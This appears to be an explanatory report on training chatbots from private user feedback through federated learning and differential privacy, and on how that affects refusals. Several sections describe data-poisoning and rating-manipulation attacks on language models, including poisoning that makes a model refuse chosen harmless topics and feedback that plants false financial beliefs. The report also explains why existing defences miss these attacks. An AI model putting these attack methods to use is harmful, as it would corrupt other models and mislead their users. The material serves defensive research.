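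When a chatbot runs on the developer's servers, the developer already has the conversations. Federated training is more useful when the model runs on the user's phone or inside a hospital, and the conversations never leave the phone or the hospital. Even then, the finished model can memorise parts of them.

### Clients that want different things

Averaging also assumes that one model can suit every client. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested clients with different preferences by giving half of them only the helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF and the other half only the harmlessness pairs.

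Two of the methods they compared train a single model for everyone. Their own method describes each client's preferences with a short list of numbers and adjusts the model's responses accordingly. GPT-4o compared the responses of a trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with those of a fixed baseline:

| Method | Helpfulness wins, 10 clients | Harmlessness wins, 10 clients | Helpfulness wins, 100 clients | Harmlessness wins, 100 clients |
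|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated DPO, one model | 52.3% | 83.1% | 41.2% | 75.3% |
| FedBiscuit, one model | 51.7% | 82.5% | 43.4% | 76.1% |
| Adjusted to each client | 73.2% | 96.3% | 60.2% | 92.5% |

The single models became more harmless but gained little or no helpfulness. With 100 clients, each with less data, their helpfulness win rates fell below 50%.

The mix of clients also influences how cautious the shared model becomes. With a smaller model and ten clients, FedBiscuit won 51.2% of helpfulness comparisons and 70.2% of harmlessness comparisons when 80% of the clients had helpfulness data. When only 20% did, the figures were 44.2% and 78.2%.

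Adjusting the model to each client avoids this compromise, but it risks weakening refusals. Someone who rewards dangerous answers may look like a client who values helpfulness, and the model could become more compliant for that person. The win rates don't measure how often the model refuses dangerous requests from such clients.

The method also reveals whether a client favours helpfulness or harmlessness, although the conversations stay private. Each client sends the server a 256-byte summary of its preferences. The server uses these summaries to group clients and passes them on to other clients in the next round.

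### Who gets a veto

Instead of averaging model weights, a server can combine scores. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, treated each country in an international opinion survey as a group. A small Gemma model predicted how people would answer the survey questions. Each group scored the predictions using its own data, and the server combined the scores into one reward. The general rule for $N$ groups with scores $r_i$ is

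$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\right)$$

As α approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. A large positive α gives the highest score and a large negative one gives the lowest. Srewa and colleagues also tried an adaptive version that gives more weight to groups the model has served badly so far.

The choice of rule often made little difference. The adaptive rule gained most when the model had to rank the possible answers. On one measure, its average score across countries was 0.61, compared with 0.58 for plain averaging. But the worst-served country scored 0.45 with the adaptive rule and 0.47 with plain averaging, although Srewa and colleagues say the adaptive rule protected that group best. They report no margins of error.

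The rule for combining groups' scores could matter much more for refusals, where groups may want opposite things. Suppose ten groups score an answer between −1 and 1, and a refusal counts as 0. Nine groups give the answer a 1, and the tenth, whose members the answer would endanger, gives it a −1. The average is 0.8, so training on the average favours the answer. Training on the lowest score, −1, favours the refusal and protects the tenth group.

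Using the lowest score from any group would let one hostile group veto any subject. If that group gave −1 to every answer about contraception, the model would learn to refuse all such questions. Using the highest score instead would let a single group win approval for any answer. A rule that protects a minority from harm also gives power to a dishonest minority, because the server can't tell from the scores which groups are honest.

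### Hiding each update in a sum

Secure aggregation deals with the privacy problem in step 3 of federated averaging. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose three phones want to report 2, 5 and −1. After they add and subtract their shared numbers, the server might receive 34, −18 and −10. Each of these is meaningless alone, but they add up to 6, as the original three do.

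The sum can still reveal one phone's update. If the owners of the other two phones work with the server, they can subtract their own updates from the sum to recover it. Summing the updates also doesn't prevent the finished model from memorising data it was trained on, so a privacy guarantee still requires adding noise.

Google's On-Device Personalization system is designed to train models on data from people's phones. The phones send their updates to a trusted execution environment, a protected computing area meant to keep its contents secret even from the people who run the machine. A program there combines the updates, adds noise and passes only the result to the developer. The aim is user-level differential privacy for each training run. Google acknowledges that administrators can look inside some existing environments of this kind, and proposes changes to prevent it.

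Secure aggregation makes manipulation harder to detect. Suppose 100 clients send updates that change how often the model refuses questions about vaccines, and the updates sum to 10. Ten clients may each have sent 1, or a single client may have sent 10, with the rest sending 0. A server that sees individual updates could investigate the outlier, but a server that sees only the sum can't distinguish the two cases.

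### Making a model refuse harmless topics

But inspecting individual updates doesn't always help. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) studied poisoning that makes a model refuse harmless questions about a topic the attacker chooses. Ten clients trained Llama2-7B, a model from 2023, for 30 rounds. The targets were questions about men or the US Democratic Party, and questions from gamers or lawyers.

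With one malicious client, the shared model refused an average of 59% of harmless requests on the chosen topics. The figure rose to 66% when the client also changed its own training objective. The model refused fewer than 10% of unrelated requests, and its scores for helpfulness and safety stayed close to normal. A developer who checked only the model's general helpfulness and its refusal of harmful requests would probably have missed the attack.

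One client in ten probably had such a large effect because the other nine clients' data didn't counteract it. Their data taught the model to follow instructions in general, and little of it would have concerned lawyers or the Democratic Party. The malicious client's updates moved the model in the same direction every round, so their effect could build up.

Al Mamun and colleagues then tested four defences with two malicious clients. Two of the defences select updates that resemble the majority, and the other two look for statistical outliers or unusual directions. The model refused 95% to 98% of requests about the Democratic Party without a defence, and still refused 91% to 97% with the defences.

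Their explanation is that the model already knows how to refuse, so making it refuse more often requires only a small change. They measure the change with the KL divergence, which expresses how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the model shows some behaviour with probability $p$, the least change that raises this to $s$ is

$$s\ln\frac{s}{p} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-p}$$

If a model refuses 5% of harmless questions about a topic, raising that rate to 90% requires a KL divergence of at least 2.4 nats from the original model. Raising the rate of a response from one in a million attempts to 90% requires at least 12.1 nats. In the federated experiment, the poisoned updates were closer to the previous shared model than the honest ones were, so defences that look for unusually large changes would be more likely to flag the honest clients.

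The experiment has limits. The model is old and small, and one client in ten was malicious, which is far more plausible among ten hospitals than among a million phones. The malicious client also wrote its own training examples, whereas a chatbot user can only rate what the model writes.

Other attackers may want a model to refuse less. Al Mamun and colleagues report that existing defences catch poisoning that makes a model answer harmful requests. In contrast, *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) found that clients that trained on unsafe examples seriously damaged the shared model's safety, and that the server could hardly distinguish their updates from honest ones. Secure aggregation therefore removes little protection against attacks that inspection would have missed, but it disables defences against those that inspection would have caught.

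### Partial remedies

A developer who uses secure aggregation can still limit the size of each update. The server can't check a hidden update directly, but cryptographic proofs can show that it is within the limit without revealing it, at the expense of extra computation. The proofs would stop a client from sending an update of size 10 when the limit is 1. They would not stop an attack that works through small updates, and poisoning with refusals can work this way.

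The server could also collect separate sums from smaller groups of clients and discard any that look odd. This weakens privacy, because each update is hidden among perhaps 100 others instead of 10,000. Discarding a group's sum also discards the honest contributions in it. If 1% of 10,000 clients were malicious and the server divided them all at random into groups of 100, about 63 of the 100 groups would contain at least one malicious client.

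Trusted hardware avoids part of this conflict. A program in the hardware's protected area could inspect individual updates and remove suspicious ones before adding noise. Users would have to trust both the hardware and the program. The privacy calculation would also have to include this filter, because which updates it removes depends on people's data. The filter could still miss poisoned refusals, as the four defences did.

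Another approach repairs the combined model and requires no access to individual updates. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, the server generated safe examples and trained the shared model on them before release, which repaired the damage. But examples of correct refusals are unlikely to fix a model that refuses too much. Outside the federated setting, Al Mamun and colleagues further trained such a model on 1,000 ordinary examples about cricket. After 150 passes through this data, the model still refused 19% to 27% of harmless requests on the targeted topics.

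Testing for unwanted refusals requires harmless prompts. For example, a developer can ask the same medical question on behalf of patients from different ethnic groups and compare the refusal rates. This works with secure aggregation too, but the developer has to think of the right groups and topics to test.

### One user's ratings

An attacker may not need to be a client in federated training. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who, like ordinary chatbot users, can write prompts and rate the responses but can't write the responses themselves or interfere with training.

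One study used KTO to train Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on a mixture of ordinary and malicious feedback. In one experiment, the attacker tried to make the model treat false financial news as true. The test was multiple choice, with one true and one false answer to each question. Without malicious feedback, the model chose the false answer 34% of the time. After training on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned, it chose the false answer about 81% of the time.

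Ordinary feedback didn't cancel the effect. Even with 10,000 ordinary examples in the training data, the model chose the false answer 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while most ordinary examples push it in unrelated ones. A recipe rating, for example, has no bearing on the model's answers about the stock market. Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so such a test would not have revealed the attack.

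The attack was weaker in conversation than the multiple-choice results suggest. When the model answered freely, false claims appeared in only 16% of its answers, even after training on 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned. The effect was also much smaller with DPO than with KTO. DPO reached 11% on a multiple-choice test about invented animals, compared with 51% to 65% for KTO on the same kind of test. In free answers, DPO reached 5%.

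Insecure code was an exception. With only 200 of 2,000 examples poisoned, the model wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that feedback can more easily make a model favour something it already knows how to do than teach it a new fact.

This could make refusals an easy target, since safety-trained models can already refuse. Al Mamun and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from theory. But the attackers in their experiment wrote the training examples, and Hillel and colleagues did not test refusals, so neither experiment shows how many ratings an attacker would need to change a model's refusals.

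A developer could make the attack harder by limiting how much each account contributes, which requires some form of user ID. User-level training would then reduce 1,000 poisoned ratings from one account to a single limited contribution per update, so the attacker would need more accounts.

### False reports from randomised phones

Local privacy can make each false report more powerful. At ε = 1, the developer's correction for randomised response multiplies differences in the reported ratings by

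$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} \approx 2.2$$

A false report that reaches the server without being randomised gets the same multiplier. Suppose 10,000 people rate a refusal, of whom 9,500 are honest and evenly split, and the other 500 want the model to stop refusing. If those 500 use the normal app and click thumbs-down, their phones flip some of their ratings too. After correcting for the flips, the developer estimates that about 52.5% of users dislike the refusal, the same as without privacy protection.

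If the 500 instead use altered software that always reports thumbs-down, the estimate rises to 55.4%, a shift of 5.4 percentage points instead of 2.5. At ε = 0.1, the multiplier is about 20, and the same 5% of users could make an evenly divided population look unanimous. The server can't identify the false reports, because a phone running unaltered software could have sent any one of them.

Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, proved that this weakness is not specific to randomised response. If $m$ of $n$ people lie about their data but let their phones randomise it properly, they can shift an average by about $m/n$. If they control the messages that their phones send, they can shift it by about

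$$\frac{m}{\varepsilon n}$$

up to a constant factor. No method of local privacy in which each phone sends a single message, without a back-and-forth exchange, can do better than this when ε is small. The reason is that strong privacy makes each message almost independent of the user's data. The server has to treat small differences between messages as evidence of large differences between people, so a small number of false messages can mislead it.

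Adding users reduces the random error but not the effect of a fixed share of attackers. With $n$ users, local privacy introduces random error on the order of $1/(\varepsilon\sqrt{n})$. Manipulation causes more error than this once the number of attackers, $m$, exceeds roughly $\sqrt{n}$, or about 1,000 among a million users.

Questions with many possible answers can be even easier to manipulate. A developer might estimate how complaints are distributed over $d$ topics by asking each of $n$ phones to report one topic. Attackers who control $m$ of those phones can then distort the whole distribution by about $m\sqrt{d}/(\varepsilon n)$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 topics and $\varepsilon = 1$, that is about ten times the distortion they could cause by lying about their own complaints. Cheu and colleagues also found that methods that are equally accurate when all users are honest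 can differ greatly in how well they resist manipulation.

### Lies before and after randomisation

For preference training, *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* gives bounds on the damage from false labels that enter before or after randomisation. Let $\rho$ be the share of false labels and $c = (e^{\varepsilon}+1)/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$ the multiplier from the correction. For a simple reward model, and ignoring constants, the error is at most

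$$\rho + \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}} \;\;\text{(false before)}, \qquad c\rho + \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}} \;\;\text{(false after)}$$

Only the second term in each bound shrinks as the developer collects more data. If 1% of labels are false and ε = 1, the part that remains is 0.01 in the first case and about 0.022 in the second.

These are upper bounds, so real attacks may do less damage. They also require preference pairs varied enough to reveal every part of the reward. The researchers believe the extra factor of $c$ is unavoidable under that condition, but suspect it could be reduced to $\sqrt{c}$ in the more general case. Their experiments with a version of GPT-2 also showed a difference between the two kinds of corruption.

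The distinction gives developers a reason to check that phones run unmodified software, which is called attestation. Attestation can ensure that a click passes through the randomisation and doesn't gain extra weight, though it can't stop someone from clicking thumbs-down dishonestly. Cheu and colleagues also recommend cryptographic methods that come closer to central privacy, such as having several parties compute the result jointly or shuffling the messages to break their link to individual users.

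*SquareχPO* points out that under central privacy, a false label can enter the data only before the developer adds noise. The developer doesn't have to correct for individual flipped labels, so a false label doesn't receive the extra multiplier.

### One account or ten

User-level central privacy provides some protection against manipulation because it limits how much one person can change the probability of any outcome, including one an attacker wants. Suppose that, without an attacker, training has a 0.1% chance of producing a model that refuses questions about contraception. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, one account can raise this chance to at most 0.27%.

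The protection weakens quickly when accounts work together. Adding ten accounts one at a time allows the probability to grow by a factor of $e$ at each step, so the combined factor is

$$e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$$

In the contraception example, five accounts could raise the probability to at most 15%. With seven, the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the probability. The allowance δ also grows with the number of accounts. If it is $10^{-5}$ for one account, it can reach about 0.13 for ten.

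The bound describes the worst case for any procedure with this guarantee, so it doesn't show that ten accounts can control the model. The limit on each person's contribution often gives a more useful estimate. If a training step uses data from 10,000 people, ten extra accounts can move the average update by at most a thousandth of the clipping limit. That is very little if many honest users rate the same topic, but it may be enough to change the model's behaviour on a topic that hardly anyone else rates, if the accounts contribute to every round.

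Record-level privacy protects much less against a persistent attacker than user-level privacy does, because its worst-case bound for ten ratings from one account is the same as the user-level bound for ten coordinated accounts. The guarantee would not meaningfully limit an attacker with hundreds of ratings, like the one in Hillel and colleagues' experiments.

Stronger noise weakens small attacks, but it also hides feedback from small honest groups. In the earlier example of retraining every five hours, the noise would obscure a lesson that only 100 people supported. This would happen whether they were people using coordinated accounts to try to block harmless answers or toxicologists warning that an answer could kill someone.

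## Rare dangerous requests under privacy protection

A chatbot can handle almost every conversation well and still be unsafe, because serious harm may come from one request in a thousand. Requests that only a toxicologist would recognise as deadly are rarer still. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the trained model, so the model is most likely to fail to learn patterns that appear in only a few records.

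The limit on what one malicious account can teach a model also applies to one honest expert. Suppose a model would refuse a new kind of poisoning request 5% of the time without having seen an example. If one training record shows the correct refusal, training at ε = 1 and δ = 0 can raise that rate to at most 13.6%. Two such records can raise it to at most 37%, and three to at most about 95%. When hundreds of records show the same refusal, the guarantee sets no practical limit.

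### Counting a harm of one in a thousand

Suppose an AI agent damages something in one of every 1,000 tasks. After each task, a different user truthfully reports whether there was any damage. The developer wants enough reports for the estimated rate to be two standard errors above zero. For a harm rate $p$, the number of exact reports needed is

$$n = \frac{4(1-p)}{p} \approx 4{,}000$$

If each user's phone randomises the answer at ε = 1, it flips 26.9% of the reports, and the developer needs about

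$$n \approx \frac{4\,e^{\varepsilon}}{(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2\,p^2} \approx 3.7\text{ million}$$

In a sample of that size, about 3,700 tasks caused damage, but the phones also flip about a million harmless reports to reports of damage. The real incidents raise the total number of damage reports by about 1,700, while the flips alone typically make it vary by about 850.

According to the two formulas, detecting a harm that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many reports if they are exact, but a hundred times as many if they are randomised.

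Central privacy is far cheaper here. A trusted collector counts the incidents and adds noise once, to the total. Goel, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Steering for Large Language Model Alignment*, give the standard formula for Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\Delta$ is the most that one record can change the result. One report changes the count by at most 1, so at ε = 1 and δ = $10^{-5}$ the noise has a standard deviation of about 4.8. The developer then needs about 12 real incidents, or 12,000 reports. At the same ε, adding the noise on users' phones instead of at the collector multiplies the number of reports by about 300.

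| Harm rate | Exact reports | Central noise, ε = 1 | Randomised reports, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 400 | 1,200 | 37,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 | 12,000 | 3.7 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40,000 | 120,000 | 370 million |
| 1 in 50,000 | 200,000 | 600,000 | 9.2 billion |

The last row matters because dangers come in many kinds. If the incidents in the example fall evenly into 50 kinds, each kind occurs once in 50,000 tasks. A developer could therefore learn that the agent sometimes causes damage long before learning what it does wrong. Minimum group sizes could also hide the individual kinds altogether.

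These figures are optimistic because they hold only if users notice all damage and never report any by mistake. If one in 1,000 users with an undamaged project wrongly reported damage, the apparent harm rate would double, and more data would not correct this error.

### When the developer can read the question

The randomised count needs so many reports because the only thing distinguishing a harmful case from a harmless one is an answer that may have been flipped. If the developer can read the prompts and only the ratings are private, rare requests are much easier to learn from.

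Suppose one request in 1,000 concerns a particular poison, and 90% of the people who rate the responses prefer a refusal. After randomisation at ε = 1, 68% appear to prefer it. About 25 ratings are then enough to put that share two standard errors above an even split, whereas three would be enough without randomisation. The developer will collect 25 ratings after about 25,000 requests if everyone rates the response.

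PrivDPO, the method that adds noise only along the line between two preferences, has a similar advantage. Jiang and colleagues prove a bound on its error in any given direction of the model's weights that depends only on the preference pairs whose gradients point partly in that direction. If conversations about cooking push the weights in directions unrelated to those for poison, the noise in the cooking labels won't interfere with what the model learns about poison.

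But if the developer has to protect the question as well, it can no longer pick out the rare requests and count their ratings separately.

### How clipping and noise affect uncommon examples

DP-SGD protects the whole record, and its two main steps, clipping gradients and adding noise, can both weaken the influence of uncommon examples. A model tends to make larger errors on unfamiliar examples, so their gradients are usually longer. If a common example has a gradient of length 1 and a rare one has a gradient of length 10, a clipping limit of 1 leaves the common gradient unchanged and shortens the rare one by 90%.

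The noise is equally large in every direction, no matter how many examples support a lesson. Suppose 100 examples in a batch of 1,000 teach the model to be polite and one teaches it to refuse a request about poison. If the noise has a standard deviation equal to the clipping limit, the lesson about politeness can be 100 times as large as the noise, while the lesson about poison can be at most as large as the noise. More training steps would let the rare lesson build up but would also use more of the privacy budget, so the developer would have to add more noise at each step.

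Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov reported these unequal effects in 2019, before chatbots became common. They found that DP-SGD reduced accuracy more for minority and vulnerable groups. Feldman's 2020 theory helps explain why. A model may have to memorise the unusual details of rare examples to classify them correctly, and differential privacy restricts such memorisation.

*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) builds on both results. Its theoretical analysis finds that DP-SGD does more damage on uncommon data than on the rest, and that the damage increases with the number of training steps.

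A better training method might avoid some of this damage. In a simplified model, *On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance* (2025) shows that private gradient descent has trouble learning rare classes, while methods that also estimate how quickly the gradient changes do not. Even these methods could not exceed the limit on how much a model can learn from one or two records.

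In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested how many times a fact must appear in the training data for a language model to learn it under DP-SGD. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a made-up place, making 15 passes through data in which each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared only once. At ε = 30, it needed 60 copies. At ε = 13 and below, it learned none, even with 60 copies.

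This is much worse than the counting example, where a dozen incidents were enough at ε = 1. The developer chooses in advance what to count, so the noise affects only one number, whereas in training the model has to learn despite noise in every weight being adjusted. The experiment was small, with five facts at each frequency, and used GPT-2, a model from 2019. It also tested invented capitals, which a model has to memorise, whereas it may be able to work out a refusal from a general rule.

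The same team fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on AI, most of them about things that didn't exist when the model was pre-trained. When asked to write about those topics, the model made correct claims at these rates:

| Training | Correct claims about AI topics |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% |
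| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% |

At ε = 8, fine-tuning produced no improvement. The privately trained models also wrote false statements in place of what they had failed to learn. A failure to learn a rare refusal could have a similar result. The model would probably respond to the dangerous request as common examples had taught it to, which is usually by answering.

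### Refusals that survive the noise

Private training does much less damage to what a model already knows. Ramesh and colleagues also tested GPT-J on 250 Wikipedia articles from its original training data and found no significant difference between private and ordinary fine-tuning. A model that has already learned from public data to refuse requests for bomb instructions may therefore keep refusing them after private training on user feedback.

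This depends on the earlier training being done without noise. VaultGemma is a 1-billion-parameter model that Google pre-trained entirely with differential privacy at ε = 2. It made correct claims about the AI topics 43.2% of the time, compared with 51.9% for a similar model trained without differential privacy.

*Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations* (2024) provides some direct evidence on refusals. The researchers fine-tuned Mixtral-8x7B to summarise everyday dialogues, some of which contained swearing or harassment. They then tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, with three different safety prompts and with none:

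| Model | Harmful requests answered, with a safety prompt | Harmful requests answered, no safety prompt | Harmless requests refused, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0–1% | 36% | 0–2% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 30–39% | 64% | 0–3% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 5–9% | 48% | 0–2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning badly weakened the model's refusals, but fine-tuning with differential privacy preserved most of them when the model had a safety prompt. The researchers attribute this to differential privacy limiting the influence of each unsafe example. The noise it adds may also have kept the model closer to its original behaviour in general. Either effect could make it harder to teach the model a new refusal.

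The experiment used dialogue summaries, not feedback about refusals, so it can't show how well private training teaches a model when to refuse. The harmless requests were also too easy to reveal much about over-refusal, since even the original model refused almost none of them.

A refusal rule can also survive noise if many examples support it. Goel and colleagues tested this with steering, which changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. They gave the model pairs of completions, one showing the desired behaviour and one the opposite, and recorded the difference in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They averaged these differences into a "steering vector" and added it to the activations whenever the model generated a response. In the private version, they clipped each difference and added noise to the average.

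The refusal experiment used 408 examples, with a total ε of 4.7. On multiple-choice questions, private steering did about as well as ordinary steering, and in some cases better. All the examples pushed the model in the same general direction, so the noise did not overwhelm their average.

The written responses give weaker support, because ordinary steering had little effect for the noise to remove. GPT-4 scored the refusal behaviour of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model at 7.86 out of 10 without steering, 7.98 with ordinary steering and 7.88 with private steering.

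The dataset also treats reluctance to answer as the goal, whether or not the request is dangerous. Steering towards refusal lowered the Llama model's score on general knowledge questions from 63.6 to 59.5 without privacy protection and to 58.3 with it, the largest drop among the seven behaviours tested. Goel and colleagues do not report whether the model was refusing those questions, but the drop suggests that a general push towards refusal worsens performance on other tasks.

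*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explains how safety training can cause over-refusal. The training teaches a model to associate refusal with the wording of harmful requests, including parts that are harmless in themselves. For example, a model might learn to refuse whenever a prompt mentions a dangerous dose. Thousands of examples may support that broad rule, while only a few show that a nurse writing a leaflet should get an answer. The noise added for privacy could therefore preserve the rule and hide the exceptions, so a developer can't assume that private training always makes a model less cautious.

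### Mixing privacy examples into DPO

Yang and colleagues used synthetic examples to discourage a model from disclosing identifiers, and they also measured the effect on harmlessness. Their method adds no formal privacy noise, so it isn't a test of differential privacy.

Each model trained on 500 pairs about helpfulness and 500 about harmlessness, plus a varying number of privacy pairs. The researchers then measured how often the model gave a higher average probability per token to the response that people had judged more harmless:

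| Privacy pairs added | 270-million-parameter model | 2-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.1% | 44.4% |
| 269 | 44.1% | 43.1% |
| 538 | 43.6% | 43.1% |
| 1,076 | 42.7% | 48.9% |

In the smaller model, harmlessness accuracy fell steadily as the number of privacy pairs increased. In the larger model, it did not fall steadily, and its average was highest with the most privacy pairs. That average is unreliable because it comes from only three training runs, with a standard deviation of 7.3 percentage points. Helpfulness accuracy changed little in either model.

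The steady fall in the smaller model is also modest, at about five of the 150 test pairs. Every run lasted 100 steps, so adding privacy pairs meant training on fewer of the others, and the share of harmlessness pairs in the training pool fell from 50% to 24%. That could explain the decline, although the share of helpfulness pairs fell just as much without reducing helpfulness accuracy.

More fundamentally, all the averages are below 50%, the score expected from guessing. Even without any privacy pairs, both models usually favoured the more harmful response. The study therefore can't show whether privacy examples would weaken a model that had already learned to refuse well. It still gives developers a reason to measure harmlessness separately, because the helpfulness scores didn't reflect the decline.

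### The missing refusal rates

No published study appears to have measured both compliance with dangerous requests and over-refusal after differentially private preference training. The Mixtral experiment measured both, but after training on summaries. The main experiments with private preference training report only averages. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to compare responses on Anthropic-HH, with a single verdict covering both helpfulness and harmlessness. Gao and Yang also report one overall win rate for that dataset.

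At ε = 1, PrivDPO's preference accuracy was 1.2 percentage points below that of ordinary DPO. If 5% of the test pairs concerned dangerous requests, that difference could come entirely from a 24-point loss on those pairs, or entirely from losses on the other pairs.

Average accuracy can favour the less safe model. Peng and colleagues' 572 corrected labels made their reward model far more likely to prefer refusals of sensitive prompts, but less accurate on harmless ones. If 5% of the prompts in a test were sensitive, the uncorrected model would score 93.6% and the corrected one 72.9%.

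Preference accuracy also doesn't measure what a model does. For PrivDPO, it shows only which of two responses training favoured. If training raised the chance of a refusal from 0.1% to 0.2% and left the dangerous answer about as likely as before, the pair would count as a success, although the model would still almost never refuse.

Ramesh and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their Wikipedia experiments. Models trained with DP-SGD often had better perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, than models trained without privacy. But the DP-SGD models' articles contained a smaller share of correct claims on average.

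A privacy guarantee doesn't cover whether a model refuses dangerous requests. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026) warns that someone might use such a guarantee to justify deploying a model without further review, even though the guarantee doesn't address content safety.

The missing test would not require huge amounts of user data, because dangerous requests don't have to be rare in a test set. A developer could train the same model with and without privacy protection, then give both versions prompts that experts had labelled as dangerous or harmless. Distinguishing a 1% rate of dangerous compliance from a 2% rate by two standard errors would take about 1,200 dangerous prompts per version. The harmless prompts would have to include difficult cases, such as the nurse's question about paracetamol. The developer would also need to report results separately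 for common and uncommon kinds of request, since a model could still refuse to explain how to build a bomb but stop refusing requests that only a few people's feedback had taught it to refuse.

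## Keeping refusals stable while learning from feedback

A developer can learn from protected user feedback without letting it determine when a model refuses. The developer could use the nurse's thumbs-down directly as a reward signal, which would discourage the refusal. Alternatively, the developer could count it towards a reward for general quality, while a separate limit on harm restricts what the model may answer, or keep it out of training and use it only to flag the refusal for a trained reviewer.

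| Use of the feedback | What enters training | Errors it can stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reward for refusals | Users' ratings of answers and refusals | Needless refusals that users dislike | The model also unlearns correct refusals that users dislike |
| Reward under a harm limit | Users' ratings and expert judgments of harm | Dangerous answers of the kinds that experts judged | Expert labels, and possible over-refusal if they are too strict |
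| Finding cases to review | Reviewers' judgments | Training on users' mistaken ratings | Reviewers' time and access to conversations |

Privacy noise does the most damage when the developer uses feedback directly as the reward, because it obscures the labels that teach the model when to refuse. Under a harm limit, the experts can write dangerous prompts themselves. These prompts need no privacy protection and can include many examples about a rare poison. If the developer uses feedback only to find cases for review, noise can't change the reviewer's labels, though it may hide a topic or waste the reviewer's time.

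### A fixed weight or a fixed limit

Training under a harm limit means solving a constrained problem. In the form that *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives, it is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

Here $r$ is the user reward, $c$ is a harm score, and $d$ is the highest average harm score the developer will accept. The middle term is the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

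A simpler method is to subtract a fixed multiple of the harm score and maximise $r - \nu c$. Suppose $c$ is 1 when the model answers a dangerous request and 0 when it refuses, and the developer is choosing between three models:

| Model | User reward | Dangerous requests answered | Score, ν = 1 | Score, ν = 5 | Score, ν = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.70 | 0.5% | 0.695 | 0.675 | 0.60 |
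| Balanced | 0.78 | 1% | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Permissive | 0.84 | 4% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

The developer would choose the balanced model with either a 1% limit or a weight of ν = 5. Suppose the next batch of feedback raises the permissive model's user reward to 1.00 and leaves the others unchanged. With the same weight, the permissive model now has the highest score, 0.80, so the developer would choose it, and dangerous answers would become four times as common. The 1% limit would still rule that model out, however much users liked it.

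In theory, for any achievable limit, some weight gives the same result. But the right weight depends on the user reward, which changes with every round of feedback.

The developer should also average harm over dangerous requests only. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the limit allows harm in 0.1% of all conversations, a model could answer every dangerous request and stay within the limit. A model could also meet any harm limit by refusing everything, so the developer needs a second limit on refusals of harmless requests. That limit would also help against attackers who use false ratings to make a model refuse a harmless topic, provided the test prompts include that topic.

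### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a chatbot this way using judgments from paid crowdworkers. The workers marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in all 14 categories of harm, then ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with each other on 69% of helpfulness judgments and 67% of safety judgments, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

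The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the safety judgments. In the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the language model then maximised

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \lambda\,(c(x,y)-d)\big]$$

This resembles the fixed weighted sum, except that the weight λ rises during training while average harm is above the limit and falls while it is below.

After three rounds, the share of harmful responses on Dai and colleagues' test prompts had fallen from 53% to 2.5%, and human judges also found the model more helpful. The team then used GPT-4 to judge the method against seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Training with weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, sacrificed one goal for the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adjustable weight. The starting model, Alpaca-7B, was small and gave harmful responses about half the time,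 so it had far more room to improve than a current chatbot.

The method limits average harm because the team found it hard to enforce safety for every response. Its cost model gives safe responses negative scores, which can cancel out the high score of a serious failure. If 99 responses score −1 and one scores +20, the average is −0.79, which meets a limit of zero. Scoring harm as 0 or 1 would prevent safe responses from cancelling out harmful ones.

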